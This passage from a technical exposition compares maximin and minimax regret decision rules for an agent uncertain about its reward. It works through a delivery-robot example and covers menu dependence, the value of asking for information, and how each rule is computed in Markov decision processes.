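A real fallback, such as the courier from the previous section, can replace the worst values. The courier's round is worth 5 under Hypothesis 1 and 0 under Hypothesis 2. A mixture that does at least as well as the courier under Hypothesis 2 can achieve at most 7.43 under Hypothesis 1, and one that does at least as well under Hypothesis 1 can achieve at most 1.4 under Hypothesis 2. The solution is then Road with a 4 per cent chance of Wait. Adding Vandalise changes nothing. Adding Gamble cuts the chance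 of Wait to 3 per cent. This change is tiny compared with Gamble's effect on minimax regret, because a mixture is considered only if it uses Gamble rarely enough to do at least as well as the courier.

Kalai and Smorodinsky proposed their solution as an alternative to John Nash's 1950 solution, which picks the agreement with the largest product of the parties' gains over the disagreement point. Nash required that removing unchosen agreements not change the choice. Kalai and Smorodinsky replaced this requirement with another: if new agreements leave one party's largest possible gain unchanged, the other party shouldn't end up worse off.

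Nash's solution comes close to avoiding both arbitrary units and menu dependence. It maximises the product of the gains over a fallback under each hypothesis. With the courier as the fallback, Road gains 2 under one hypothesis and 1 under the other, for a product of 2, and no mixture does better. Rescaling the rewards under one hypothesis multiplies every product by the same number, and adding a constant to them leaves the gains unchanged, so the robot takes Road in any units. It also takes Road with or without Gamble and Vandalise on the menu.

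This doesn't contradict Sen's theorem, because the ranking of two policies also depends on the courier's values, which violates independence. The two fixed outcomes in the previous section avoid the theorem in the same way. A rule can therefore avoid depending on either units or the rest of the menu if the designers can defend a fixed point of comparison. However, the product gives no guidance if nothing beats the courier under both hypotheses, and listing the garden hypothesis twice gives it more influence by squaring its gain.

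### When the menu is every policy in the environment

Chernoff imagined someone removing an option, but the menu in a Markov decision process normally contains every policy that the actions allow. The environment then determines the best value J_i*, so no reversal can occur while the environment stays the same, and the objection loses most of its practical force. It still applies if the menu is the set of policies that a particular neural network can represent, since a larger network could add a policy like Gamble.

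The environment can also change, as it does when the builder leaves the plank. A defender of minimax regret can say that the switch to Shortcut is right, because an agent that takes the road may now miss out on 11 units of reward rather than 3. A critic can answer that the road is as fast and as gentle on the garden as before, and that the designers have learned nothing about whether speed or the garden matters more. Which argument is better depends on whether the designers care about missed opportunities or only about results.

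Designers who side with the critic can keep the old benchmarks of 10 and 2 after the plank arrives. Gamble's regrets are then −8 and 22, Road's are still 3 and 1, and the robot stays with Road. This rule is maximin with fixed offsets, so it no longer depends on the current menu, but the designers must justify using the old environment as the benchmark.

The menu shrinks as the agent acts, even if the environment doesn't change. Suppose the robot plans to take Shortcut because Gamble is available, then passes the turning for the plank, which rules out Gamble but leaves Shortcut, Road and Wait. If it recomputes regret over these three policies, it switches to Road, although it has learned nothing new. Hayashi (2008), in *Context dependence and consistency in dynamic choice under uncertainty*, asks how far choices can depend on the available options and still be consistent over time.

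Halpern and Leung (2015), in *Minimizing Regret in Dynamic Decision Problems*, separate the policies an agent can still choose from those it uses to compute regret. They prove that if the agent keeps the options it has given up in the regret computation, and receives no new information, its preferences don't reverse. A robot that kept counting Gamble when computing regret would stay with Shortcut. They use the same idea to explain procrastination. In their example, a student who plans to start studying tomorrow puts it off again when tomorrow comes if the lost options drop out of the comparison, but not if they stay in. Some philosophers and economists would object that it is irrational to care about options that no longer exist.

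Halpern and Leung show that when an agent gains information by asking its user questions along the way, keeping the lost options is still necessary to rule out reversals but no longer sufficient. The agent's beliefs must also satisfy a condition, and a simpler one from earlier work often fails in practice. An agent that maximises expected utility under a single prior avoids reversals because its preferences between plans stay consistent as it updates.

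## When do the two rules recommend different policies, and which should be trusted?

In the delivery robot's original table, maximin selects waiting and minimax regret selects taking the road. Maximin maximizes a policy's lowest value, v(π), while minimax regret minimizes its largest regret, R(π). The two rules can disagree only if the best values J_i* differ across the candidate reward functions.

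### When the rules agree

The rules always agree if the best value is the same number C under every hypothesis, as it is after range normalisation. Every policy then satisfies

R(π) = C − v(π).

For the robot, subtracting 8 from every policy's value under Hypothesis 1 makes the best value 2 under both hypotheses. Both rules therefore rank all the policies in the same order, and both pick Road.

The rules also agree if one policy is best under every hypothesis. Minimax regret picks that policy because its regret is always zero. Maximin picks it too, because no other policy has a higher value under any hypothesis, so none can have a higher worst-case value.

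Policies may tie under maximin in this second case. If Shortcut were worth 10 under Hypothesis 1 and 2 under Hypothesis 2, it would be best under both, but maximin would rank it equal to Wait because each has a lowest value of 2. Minimax regret would still select Shortcut. Wald's theory also included what Savage calls the principle of admissibility, which discards an option if another is at least as good in every state and better in some. That principle removes Wait and any other policy that ties in this way.

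The rules can agree even when neither condition holds. If we subtract 10 from the values under Hypothesis 1, the best values under the two hypotheses are 0 and 2, and no policy is best under both, but both rules pick Road.

### How far apart the rules can be

Let M be the largest of the best values, m the smallest, and D = M − m the gap between them. Every policy satisfies

m ≤ R(π) + v(π) ≤ M.

To prove the upper limit, take the hypothesis that gives π its largest regret. Under that hypothesis, the best value is at most M and π's value is at least v(π), so R(π) is at most M − v(π). For the lower limit, take the hypothesis that gives π its lowest value. Under that hypothesis, the best value is at least m, so π's regret, and therefore R(π), is at least m − v(π).

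Now let π_v be the maximin policy and π_r the minimax regret policy. Their two sums both lie between m and M, so they differ by at most D. Rearranging gives

[R(π_v) − R(π_r)] + [v(π_v) − v(π_r)] ≤ D.

The first bracketed expression is the extra regret that an agent risks by following maximin, and the second is the guaranteed value that it gives up by following minimax regret. Neither can be negative, because π_r minimizes the largest regret and π_v maximizes the lowest value. Since the two expressions add up to at most D, neither can exceed D.

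For the robot, D is 10 − 2 = 8. Wait's largest regret is 8, which is 5 more than Road's. Road's lowest value is 1, which is 1 less than Wait's. Both shortfalls are within the limit, and they add up to 6.

Either shortfall can come close to D on its own. Suppose the robot can only wait, which is worth 2 under both hypotheses, or take a new route worth 10 under Hypothesis 1 and 1.9 under Hypothesis 2. Maximin recommends waiting, which raises the lowest value from 1.9 to 2 but also raises the largest regret from 0.1 to 8. Now suppose the new route is worth −5.9 under Hypothesis 2 instead. Minimax regret recommends the route, which reduces the largest regret from 8 to 7.9 but also reduces the lowest value from 2 to −5.9.

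Designers can compute D before applying either rule, since it requires only the best policy under each hypothesis taken alone. If D is small compared with the differences they care about, the choice of rule matters little. A large D doesn't prove that the rules disagree, because it may come only from an arbitrary offset.

### Hypotheses under which every policy scores low

The two rules most often disagree because of a hypothesis under which all the policies do badly. Suppose the designers add a third hypothesis, that the customer has cancelled the order. Any trip or long wait at the gate then wastes the robot's time, and Shortcut wastes very slightly less than the other policies.

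| Policy | Hyp. 1 | Hyp. 2 | Order cancelled | Lowest value | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | 10 | −6 | −19.9 | **−19.9** | 8 |
| Road | 7 | 1 | −20 | −20 | **3** |
| Wait | 2 | 2 | −20 | −20 | 8 |

Maximin now sends the robot across the garden. Compared with Road, this route scores 0.1 points higher if the customer has cancelled and 7 points lower if the garden matters most. The speed and garden hypotheses no longer affect maximin's choice, because every policy has its lowest value under the cancellation hypothesis. Minimax regret still picks Road, because no policy has regret above 0.1 if the order is cancelled.

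The values are supposed to measure how much each outcome matters, so a point near the bottom of the scale counts for as much as a point near the top. A defender of maximin might argue that a tenth of a point matters more when things are already going badly, but the values should already reflect that.

The same thing happens when the designers know only a lower and an upper bound for each reward. A policy collects rewards with frequencies that are never negative, so its value is lowest when every reward is at its lower bound. Maximin is then ordinary planning with the lower bounds, and the upper bounds have no effect. Minimax regret uses both, because a rival policy outperforms the agent's by the most when the rewards that only the rival collects are at their upper bounds.

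*Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) describes a similar problem in training agents to find their way through mazes. The reward is known and the maze is uncertain, so each possible maze takes the place of a hypothesis about the reward. A second program, the adversary, designs the mazes. If the adversary earns points for lowering the agent's score, its best option is to wall off the goal. Every policy fails in such a maze, so the agent gets no useful practice.

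The alternative trains a rival agent alongside the main agent and rewards the adversary for how far the rival outscores the main agent. Both agents score zero in an unsolvable maze, so the adversary gains only from mazes that the rival can solve and the main agent can't. As the main agent improves, the adversary has to produce harder mazes that are still solvable. Agents trained this way coped better with unfamiliar mazes than agents trained against an adversary that simply minimizes their score. However, the gap between the two scores is only an estimate of regret. If the rival can't solve a maze either, the adversary gets no reward for it, even when a solution exists.

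Dennis and colleagues also prove that minimax regret avoids unnecessary failures under certain conditions. Suppose every outcome is either a success or a failure, and let C be the gap between the worst success and the best failure. Suppose also that scores within each class differ by less than C, and that some policy succeeds wherever success is possible. That policy's regret is below C in every maze, because its outcome is always in the same class as the best policy's. A policy that fails in a solvable maze has a regret of at least C there, so minimax regret never picks such a policy.

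Maximin has no such guarantee. In the paper's example, policy A scores 0 in both of two mazes, while policy B scores 100 in one and −1 in the other, where no policy can succeed. Maximin picks A because its worst score is one point higher, even though A never succeeds.

The proof compares scores only within a maze, so it would still hold if we added a different constant to the scores in each maze. But it requires the gap between success and failure to be large in every maze, measured on a common scale. For reward hypotheses, this means the stakes have to be comparable.

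### Randomising over policies

Randomizing between policies can reduce the largest regret even when it can't raise the lowest value. The mixture described earlier, 80 per cent Road and 20 per cent Shortcut, cuts the robot's largest regret from 3 to 2.4. The small chance of Shortcut reduces regret under Hypothesis 1, where Road's regret was largest. It increases regret under Hypothesis 2, but Road's regret there was low enough that the maximum still falls.

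No mixture can guarantee more than Wait's 2, because no policy is worth more than 2 under Hypothesis 2. When mixtures are allowed, the minimax regret policy's lowest value is −0.4. The two shortfalls are then 5.6 in regret and 2.4 in value, which add up to D.

Choosing between policies at random can raise the maximin value when the policies have their lowest values under different hypotheses. If the designers subtract 10 from Hypothesis 1, Road is worth −3 and 1, and Shortcut is worth 0 and −6. Taking Shortcut with probability 0.4 and Road otherwise gives −1.8 under both hypotheses, which is better than Road's lowest value of −3. *Minimax Regret Optimisation for Robust Planning in Uncertain Markov Decision Processes* (Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes, 2020) notes that minimax regret planning also needs randomised policies in general, because the agent has to hedge against several possible models.

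### Paying to learn the correct hypothesis

Suppose the robot can ask its designers which hypothesis is correct and then follow the best policy for that hypothesis. Asking reduces its reward by 0.5 under either hypothesis, so this new policy, Ask, has a value of 9.5 under Hypothesis 1 and 1.5 under Hypothesis 2.

| Policy | Hyp. 1 | Hyp. 2 | Lowest value | Largest regret | Lowest value with 10 subtracted from Hyp. 1 |
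|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | 10 | −6 | −6 | 8 | −6 |
| Road | 7 | 1 | 1 | 3 | −3 |
| Wait | 2 | 2 | **2** | 8 | −8 |
| Ask | 9.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | **0.5** | **−0.5** |

Under minimax regret, the robot asks, because it can then lose no more than the cost of the question. Under maximin, it waits, because the worst-case value is 1.5 if it asks and 2 if it waits. Waiting saves half a point if the garden matters but gives up 7.5 points if speed matters.

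Subtracting 10 from every value under Hypothesis 1 makes maximin recommend asking too. If the robot can't randomise, maximin recommends asking for any reduction between 0.5 and 15.5. With a smaller reduction the robot waits, and with a larger one it takes Shortcut without asking, because the speed hypothesis then gives the lower scores. Under maximin, an arbitrary offset can therefore decide whether the robot consults anybody, while minimax regret recommends asking at every offset.

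The rules also differ in how much reward the robot should give up to learn the answer. In the original table, it should give up nothing under maximin. Under minimax regret, it should give up as much as 3, the largest regret it would otherwise face, or as much as 2.4 if it can randomise.

No information can make a policy worth more than J_i* under hypothesis i, so the maximin value can never exceed m, the smallest J_i*. If some policy already guarantees m, information can't raise the maximin value, even if it is free and perfectly accurate. Maximin doesn't recommend gathering information here because Wait guarantees m. In the ladder example from Savage's 1954 book, throwing the ladder away also guarantees m, so maximin gives no reason to run even a free test.

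Savage gives another example, in which minimax regret recommends paying for evidence. Of three coins, either two are pennies and one is a dime, or two are dimes and one is a penny. A player has to guess the type of the odd coin and loses 8 for a wrong guess. Looking at one coin costs 1. The player also pays a tax of 10 if the odd coin is a penny and receives a bonus of 20 if it is a dime, whatever the guess. Without looking, the player can do no better than guess by tossing a fair coin, which has an expected regret of 4. If the player looks at a coin chosen at random and guesses the opposite type, the guess is wrong one time in three, so the expected regret is 1 + 8/3, or about 3.67. This is less than 4, so minimax regret recommends looking.

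The tax and bonus affect value but cancel out of regret. When the odd coin is a penny, a player can get at most −10, and always guessing "penny" guarantees that amount. Looking would lower the guarantee by the fee, so maximin recommends against it. Without the tax and bonus, the best value would be zero in every case, so the two rules would agree and recommend looking.

Arbitrary side payments aren't necessary to produce the problem. Savage discusses a case from the statisticians Hodges and Lehmann in which a person has watched n tosses of a coin with an unknown probability p of heads. The person names a number q between 0 and 1, then pays (1 − q)² if the next toss is heads and q² if it is tails. The expected income is

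−(q − p)² − p(1 − p).

The term p(1 − p) doesn't depend on q, so it acts as an offset that differs from one value of p to another. It costs most at p = 1/2, where even the best forecast loses 1/4 on average. Naming q = 1/2 loses exactly 1/4 whatever p is. Maximin therefore names 1/2, even after a thousand heads in a row. Regret is (q − p)², which leaves out the offset, and minimax regret makes use of the tosses. Its expected regret is

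1 / [4(1 + √n)²],

or about 0.002 after 100 tosses. Always naming 1/2 has a regret of up to 0.25.

### Can minimax regret ignore information too?

Savage thought that only maximin was open to this complaint. Parmigiani (1992), in *Minimax, Information and Ultrapessimism*, disagrees and gives an example in which minimax regret disregards evidence and maximin does not. He also finds that, in sequential problems with two final options, for any payoff table with at least three states there is an experiment that the minimax rule would disregard, whether or not the table contains regrets.

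This can happen, for example, if the robot has a third hypothesis, that privacy matters most, under which the regrets are 6 for Shortcut, 1 for Road and 0 for Wait. The mixture of Road and Shortcut has a regret of 2 under this hypothesis, so its largest regret is still 2.4. For a cost of 0.1, the robot can read a sign that reveals whether the privacy hypothesis is correct. The sign doesn't help distinguish between the speed and garden hypotheses, where the regret is 2.4. Reading it would raise the largest regret to 2.5, so the robot doesn't read it, although doing so would save 2 points if privacy mattered most.

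Sadler (2015), in *Minimax and the value of information*, defends minimax regret against this criticism by pointing out that one can always devise an experiment that a minimax regret agent would pay for, whereas in some problems no experiment has any value to a maximin agent. In the robot's case, a complete answer to its question reduces the largest regret to the price of asking, so the answer is worth buying whenever that price is below the regret the agent already faces. Maximin has no similar guarantee, because a policy may already attain the limit m.

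Sadler adds that an agent with a prior would also be unwilling to give up any reward for some relevant experiments. Suppose the robot gives Hypothesis 1 a probability of 0.4, and a test can only change this to 0.3 or 0.5. Road has the highest average value at all three probabilities, so the test is relevant but can't change the decision. Turning down some evidence is therefore not enough to show that an agent's rule fails. Savage's objection is strongest where an agent using maximin would turn down every possible experiment, including a free and nearly perfect one.

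*When Ignorance is Bliss* shows that ignoring an observation is optimal in the worst case when an agent knows how likely each answer to a question is but not how the observation is related to the answer. Suppose the robot knows that speed matters most with probability 0.4, and then a gardener makes a hand signal the robot has never seen. Road has an average value of 3.4 whatever the signal means, but a plan that depended on the signal would average less under at least one possible meaning.

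### Where maximin value is the better choice

Maximin is most convincing when values have common units, zero has a real meaning, and there is a level below which the outcome must not fall. Suppose each point is a euro and the robot's operator goes out of business if a delivery earns less than 1.50. Wait earns 2 under both hypotheses, so the operator survives. Road might earn only 1, which would put the operator out of business even though Road's largest regret is just 3.

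Maximin can also protect an agent against unfamiliar dangers, such as the lava in *Inverse Reward Design*, when minimax regret may not, because regret counts a missed gain as heavily as a loss of the same size. Suppose crossing some unfamiliar ground could be worth anything from −10 to 10, and going around it is worth −1. An agent using maximin goes around. Crossing has a maximum regret of 9 and going around has a maximum regret of 11, so an agent using minimax regret crosses. If it can randomise, it crosses with probability 0.55.

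A designer who knows that unfamiliar ground is never better than neutral can limit its worth to between −10 and 0. The largest regret from going around it is then 1, and both rules recommend going around. Minimax regret is therefore safe here only if the reward set already encodes the relevant knowledge about danger. Maximin requires less of that knowledge, but it requires a sensible zero for the unfamiliar ground.

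The main practical objection to maximin is that it can favour inaction, as in the example of the robot at the gate. Doing nothing often has a similar, modest value under every hypothesis, while any useful action helps under some and does harm under others. Whether inaction is prudent depends on what the agent loses by it, and maximin counts that loss only if it lowers the policy's worst value.

Designers who need a floor can discard every policy that might fall below it and apply minimax regret to the rest, instead of maximising the lowest value. They still measure regret against the best value that any of the original policies achieves under each hypothesis. With a floor of 1.5, only Wait and Ask remain, and the robot asks. It gives up half a euro of guaranteed income for the chance of earning 7.50 more. If the designers change a hypothesis's offset, they have to move its floor by the same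 amount.

### Where minimax regret is the better choice

Minimax regret suits reward hypotheses whose offsets have no meaning, as long as losing one point is about equally serious under each. Reward functions inferred from people's preferences often fit this description.

Minimax regret also suits decisions for which someone will later ask whether a better option was available. Rigter and colleagues recommend it for planning in safety-critical fields such as medicine, where regulators examine a fixed policy before anyone uses it. Some patients may do badly whatever treatment they receive. Judging a treatment plan by its lowest value can let those patients determine the plan for everyone, even if the plan makes little difference to them. Minimax regret gives more weight to patients for whom the choice of treatment matters. A regulator mainly concerned with preventing serious harm to any patient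 would still want a guaranteed minimum outcome.

Rigter and colleagues also describe how maximin can become more conservative when a planning method assumes, as many do, that each uncertain quantity varies independently. This assumption allows all the quantities to take their worst values at once. It can also make minimax regret overcautious, because it lets the opponent combine parts of different models that could never be correct together.

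The strongest objection to minimax regret is that it can accept a very poor outcome to avoid missing a large gain. For example, it prefers the route worth 10 or −5.9 to a certain 2. The guarantee that no other policy would have done much better is of little use to someone who can't survive the outcome. The recommendation can also change when another policy becomes available, as Gamble showed, and it depends on the relative scale of the hypotheses.

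Both rules produce poor policies if the set of hypotheses is too wide. Savage describes a manufacturer of paper napkins who has to decide how much to spend on checking quality but doesn't know how customers will react to quality. If the manufacturer can't gather evidence about customers, Savage writes, a rigorous use of the minimax rule "would remove him from the paper-napkin business". He thought that in practice people use personal probabilities for the customers and increasingly use minimax methods for the napkins. Designers of the delivery robot could similarly use a prior for the questions on which they have a reasonable opinion and keep a worst-case rule for the rest.

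## How are the two rules computed, and how do they compare in planning problems?

The delivery robot's three policies fit in a table, but most sequential problems have far too many policies to list. A problem with ten states and five actions has 5^10, or about 9.8 million, deterministic policies. Planners therefore often describe a policy by the visitation frequencies f(s, a) introduced earlier.

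### A finite list of reward hypotheses

Every policy's frequencies satisfy one equation for each state s′:

(sum over a of f(s′, a)) = α(s′) + γ × (sum over s and a of P(s′ | s, a) × f(s, a)).

Here α(s′) is the probability of starting in s′, and P(s′ | s, a) is the probability of moving to s′ after taking action a in state s. The total frequency of a state is the chance of starting there plus the discounted chance of arriving there later. Conversely, any non-negative numbers that satisfy these equations are the frequencies of some policy. In state s, that policy takes action a with probability f(s, a) divided by the total frequency of s.

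The policy's value under hypothesis i is the sum of r_i(s, a) × f(s, a), written r_i · f. Since this is linear in f, each rule becomes a linear program, an optimisation problem with a linear objective and linear constraints. Maximin is

maximise v, subject to r_i · f ≥ v for every i,

and minimax regret is

minimise δ, subject to J_i* − r_i · f ≤ δ for every i.

In both programs, f must also satisfy the equations for the states. The two programs are the same size, but the second needs every J_i* in advance, which means solving one ordinary planning problem per hypothesis. Both can be solved in polynomial time, meaning the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. This assumes that the agent may randomise and that the transition probabilities are known and the same under every hypothesis.

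For the garden robot, f reduces to the probabilities of the three policies. The second program gives the earlier mixture of Road and Shortcut, with δ = 2.4. A solver also returns a multiplier for each constraint, which measures how much the optimum would change if the constraint were slightly looser. The multipliers here are 0.7 and 0.3, which match the probabilities in Wald's least favourable prior.

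Designers can apply a normalisation by changing the constraints. With zero z_i and unit u_i, the maximin constraint becomes r_i · f − z_i ≥ u_i v, and the minimax regret constraint becomes J_i* − r_i · f ≤ u_i δ, where z_i cancels. Range normalisation also needs the lowest value under each hypothesis, so it requires solving one more planning problem per hypothesis, with the signs of the rewards reversed.

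### Rewards known only within bounds

Designers may have bounds on the rewards instead of a list of hypotheses. Regan and Boutilier describe the reward set with linear inequalities, such as a lower and an upper bound on each r(s, a). These inequalities define a polytope, a region with flat sides and corners.

Both rules depend only on the corners. For a fixed policy, the value r · f is linear in r, so it is lowest at a corner. The best achievable value is the maximum of many linear functions of r, so regret is convex in r and, on a bounded polytope, highest at a corner. In principle, designers could list the corners as hypotheses and use the programs above, but 50 reward entries with separate bounds have 2^50 corners, more than 10^15, which is too many to list.

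Maximin can be computed without the list. For a fixed f, finding the lowest value is a linear program. If the bounds are Cr ≤ d, then by the duality theorem of linear programming, this lowest value equals the highest value of −d · y over all y ≥ 0 that satisfy Cᵀy = −f. The planner can therefore maximise −d · y over f and y together, in a single linear program with one extra variable per bound.

This approach fails for minimax regret because the opponent picks both a reward r and a rival policy g to maximise r · g − r · f, and r · g is a product of two unknowns. Finding the worst reward for a fixed rival policy is a linear program, and finding the best rival policy for a fixed reward is an ordinary planning problem. But a planner that alternates between these two steps can stop at a pair that neither step improves, even though another pair would give more regret.

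Huan Xu and Shie Mannor proved in 2009 that finding the minimax regret policy for such a reward set is NP-hard (reported in Regan and Boutilier, 2010, *Robust Policy Computation in Reward-Uncertain MDPs Using Nondominated Policies*). No algorithm can therefore solve every such problem in polynomial time unless P = NP, which few computer scientists expect, though particular problems may still be easy.

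### Adding one constraint at a time

Most of the corners have no effect on the answer. Regan and Boutilier's 2009 method, from the paper on reward elicitation, looks for the few that do:

1. Start with a short list of pairs, each consisting of a reward function and a rival policy.
2. Solve the master problem, a linear program that finds the policy with the smallest largest regret against the pairs on the list.
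3. Solve the subproblem, which finds the pair that gives this policy the most regret when the opponent may use any permitted reward and any rival.
4. If the two regrets are equal, stop. Otherwise, add the new pair to the list and return to step 2.

The master problem limits the opponent's choices, so its value is a lower bound on the minimax regret. The subproblem finds the maximum regret of an actual policy, which is an upper bound. When the two bounds are equal, the policy minimizes maximum regret.

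Suppose the list starts with only one pair, Hypothesis 1 and its best policy, Shortcut. Solving the master problem gives Shortcut, with a regret of 0. Solving the subproblem then gives Hypothesis 2 and Wait, for which Shortcut has a regret of 8. With both pairs on the list, the master problem gives the mixture of Shortcut and Road, with a regret of 2.4. The subproblem also gives 2.4, so the method stops.

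The subproblem is a mixed-integer program, in which some variables must be 0 or 1. For each state and action, a variable I(s, a) is 1 if the rival takes action a in state s, and exactly one action per state gets a 1. Deterministic rivals are enough, because every reward function has a deterministic best policy. If Q(s, a) is the rival's value from taking action a in state s and continuing with its policy, the constraint

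V(s) ≤ Q(s, a) + M × [1 − I(s, a)]

stops V(s) from exceeding Q(s, a) for the chosen action. For the other actions, the number M is large enough to make the constraint irrelevant. The program then maximises the rival's value minus the agent's. With 10 states and 5 actions, it has 50 such variables, and solving it takes up nearly all of the computing time.

Regan and Boutilier also tested a faster version that lets I(s, a) take fractional values, which turns the subproblem into a linear program. The resulting V can include part of M, which makes it unreliable, so they keep only the reward function and find its best policy by ordinary planning. The regret they obtain is real, since the reward is permitted, but another reward might give more. The method can therefore stop too early and report a regret that is too low, so the policy no longer has a guarantee. On random problems, the average error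 in minimax regret was well under 10 per cent.

In 2009 the exact version was feasible only for small problems, and its running time grew faster than the number of states. But the gap between the two regrets shrank quickly in the first few rounds. A designer who stops the exact version early still knows the largest regret the current policy can have, because the subproblem computes it.

### Listing the possible rivals

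The opponent's rival policy is always the best policy for some permitted reward, so Regan and Boutilier (2010) compute all such policies in advance. For each one, a small linear program finds the reward that gives it the greatest advantage over the agent's current policy. Choosing the policy and reward with the largest advantage solves the subproblem without a mixed-integer program. On very small random problems, with 3 to 7 states, this took roughly a tenth of the time.

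To find these policies, their algorithm starts a list with one policy and tests small changes to each policy on the list, such as taking a different action once in some state and then continuing as before. If a changed policy is better than every listed policy under some permitted reward, the algorithm adds the best policy for that reward to the list. It stops when no change to any listed policy passes this test.

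The number of possible rivals depends mainly on how many parameters describe the reward. When the reward depended on two attributes of the state, going from 4 to 64 states raised the average number of rivals only from 3.5 to 11.3. Adding reward parameters to 64-state problems had a far larger effect.

| Reward parameters | Average number of possible rivals | Average time to find them |
|---|---|---|
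| 2 | 2 | 1 second |
| 4 | 10 | 5 seconds |
| 6 | 760 | 20 minutes |
| 8 | 6,116 | 22 hours |

Minimax regret is hard to compute in general, but it can be computed in polynomial time if the number of possible rival policies grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. The computation is therefore much easier when the designer is unsure about two or three weights than when every entry of the reward function is uncertain.

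When the full list of policies is too long, a planner can use part of it. Let ε be the most that using only the policies in that part can lower the best achievable value under any permitted reward. The computed minimax regret is then at most ε too low. Regan and Boutilier, in *Robust Online Optimization of Reward-uncertain MDPs*, also adjust the list while a user answers questions. Each answer shrinks the reward set, so some policies are no longer best under any remaining reward. Removing them makes room for others that reduce ε. In one of their tests, 500 policies reduced ε to well under 1 per cent of its initial value.

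### Choosing questions for the user

Regan and Boutilier wanted to compute minimax regret mainly to decide what to ask a user. They generated 20 random problems with 10 states, 5 actions and a discount factor of 0.95. Each problem had a hidden true reward and random bounds on its 50 reward entries. Each question was whether one entry was above the midpoint of its interval, so each answer halved that interval.

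They compared two ways of choosing which entry to ask about. The first is to ask about the entry with the widest interval. The second is to multiply each interval's width by how often the current policy visits that state and action, because an entry that a policy rarely collects has little effect on its value. Under minimax regret, the second method also uses the rival policy's visits, so it can find a reward that the agent is missing out on. Maximin has no rival policy, so the method uses only the maximin policy's visits.

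With minimax regret and visit-weighted questions, the largest possible regret fell to zero, meaning the best policy had been found, after fewer than 100 questions on average, or less than two per entry. The policy was already close to the best after fewer than 50, but proving this took more questions. The visit-weighted procedure never asked about most entries, but asked up to eight questions about a few important ones. At the end, the reward intervals still had 67.8 per cent of their original total length, compared with 15.6 per cent when the procedure always asked about the widest interval.

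Except in the early stages, this procedure also guaranteed a higher lowest value than the procedures that used maximin. This was possible because the procedures asked different questions and so ended up with different reward sets. For the same reward set, no policy has a higher lowest value than the maximin policy. The result shows that regret is a good guide to what to ask, but not which rule to follow once the questions stop. Designers could choose questions by regret and then follow the maximin policy, a combination that Regan and Boutilier didn't test.

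The minimax regret policies also did much better under the hidden true reward. This measure favours neither rule, because under any single reward, the policy with less regret has the higher value. But the way the problems were generated probably hurt maximin. Maximin uses the lower bound of each reward interval, and the true rewards are very unlikely to all lie at the bottom of 50 randomly placed intervals.

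In a second test, the problem was to divide three units of computing resources between two servers as demand changed. It had 90 states, 10 actions and 900 reward entries. After 200 regret-guided questions, regret had fallen almost to zero. Those questions covered about 107 different entries on average, or 12 per cent of the total, while the questions chosen with maximin covered just over 68 per cent. This test used the faster approximation, which can understate the largest regret, but the loss under the true reward also fell almost to zero.

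Both tests used one scale for all the possible rewards. In the random problems, every true reward was drawn from the same fixed interval, and the bounds were in that interval's units. Neither test covered hypotheses with separate offsets or scales, such as one in minutes saved and another in plants left standing, so the results don't show how well either rule works when the units are arbitrary.

### An opponent who can change the reward at each step

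Many planning methods use dynamic programming, which works backwards from the end of the task, solving one step at a time. It is fast, but it can let the opponent choose a new reward at each step. Regan and Boutilier rejected it for minimax regret because it gives the opponent too much power.

Suppose the robot must cross two gardens in a row and can choose only Shortcut or Wait in each. Shortcut has a regret of 0 under the speed hypothesis and 8 under the garden hypothesis, and Wait has the reverse. Ignoring discounting, using each policy once gives a total regret of 8 under either hypothesis, while using the same policy twice gives 16 under one of them. Minimax regret therefore selects one of each. If the opponent can switch hypotheses between gardens, every plan has a largest regret of 16, so minimax regret doesn't favor any of them. Switching lets the opponent use a reward that the designers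 never considered possible, in which speed matters in one garden and plants matter in the other.

Rigter and colleagues developed a dynamic-programming method for problems where both the costs and the transition probabilities are uncertain. It adds up the regret of each step, which is the value lost by taking the chosen action and then acting optimally, instead of acting optimally from the start of that step. For a single known model, these losses add up to the policy's total regret.

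The original paper claimed that the method was exact when the uncertainty about each state and action is independent of the rest. Rigter and colleagues note that the February 2023 version comes with a correction describing an error in the original. A small example shows that independence isn't enough. A robot can take the road for a certain 5 or enter a garden, where it can follow a gravel path worth 3 or cross a lawn worth anything from 0 to 10. Only the lawn's value is uncertain, so the independence condition holds. The policy of entering the garden and following the gravel has a largest regret of 7, which occurs when the lawn is worth 10. The step-by-step calculation instead gives 9. It adds a loss of 2 for entering the garden, which occurs if the lawn is worth 3 or less, to a loss of 7 for following the gravel, which occurs if the lawn is worth 10. This total is too high because it uses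 two different values for the same lawn.

*Adaptive Policy Portfolios for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) proves that minimising the largest regret is NP-hard even when the uncertainty about the dynamics is independent across states and actions, so an efficient exact method for this case is unlikely to exist.

The method is still useful as an approximation, because giving the opponent more freedom can only raise the computed regret. Rigter and colleagues reduce the overestimate by making the opponent keep the same model for n steps before switching. They tested this on 250 random medical problems, scaling the results so that the worst method on each problem scored 1. Increasing n from 1 to 3 lowered the average largest regret from 0.60 to 0.50 but raised the computing time from 5 to 78 seconds.

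Their method generally had a lower largest regret than maximin planning in tests on medical treatment, disaster rescue and underwater navigation. This is expected, since the method was designed to reduce regret. The results don't include each policy's lowest value, which maximin maximizes, so they don't show which rule is better for a patient or a rescue team.

With larger n, the method also outperformed the best deterministic policy that considers only the current state. Rigter and colleagues attribute this to memory, since their n-step plans can depend on the time as well as the state. When the dynamics are uncertain, an agent can also use its experience to infer which model is correct. If the dynamics are known and the agent gets no feedback about the reward, memory doesn't help, because any policy with memory has the same visitation frequencies as some randomised policy without it.

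### Separate sources of difficulty

Computing the two rules can be hard for several different reasons, and only some of them involve uncertain rewards.

| What is uncertain | May the agent randomise? | Maximin value | Minimax regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward, from a finite list | Yes | Linear program | Linear program after finding each J_i* |
| Reward, within linear bounds | Yes | Linear program | NP-hard |
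| Reward, from a finite list | No | NP-hard | NP-hard |
| Dynamics, from a finite list | Either | NP-hard | NP-hard |
| Dynamics, independently for each state and action | Yes | Dynamic programming | NP-hard |

Both rules are hard to compute when the policy must be deterministic, even with known dynamics and only two reward hypotheses. Suppose the robot starts at one of n crossings, chosen at random, and must turn left or right. At crossing i, turning left earns w_i under Hypothesis 1 and nothing under Hypothesis 2, and turning right does the reverse. A deterministic policy therefore divides the numbers w_1, …, w_n into a left group and a right group. To apply either rule, the robot must make the two groups' totals as equal as possible, and deciding whether they can be exactly equal is a classic NP-hard problem. A robot that can toss a coin at each crossing gets the best guarantee without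 solving this problem.

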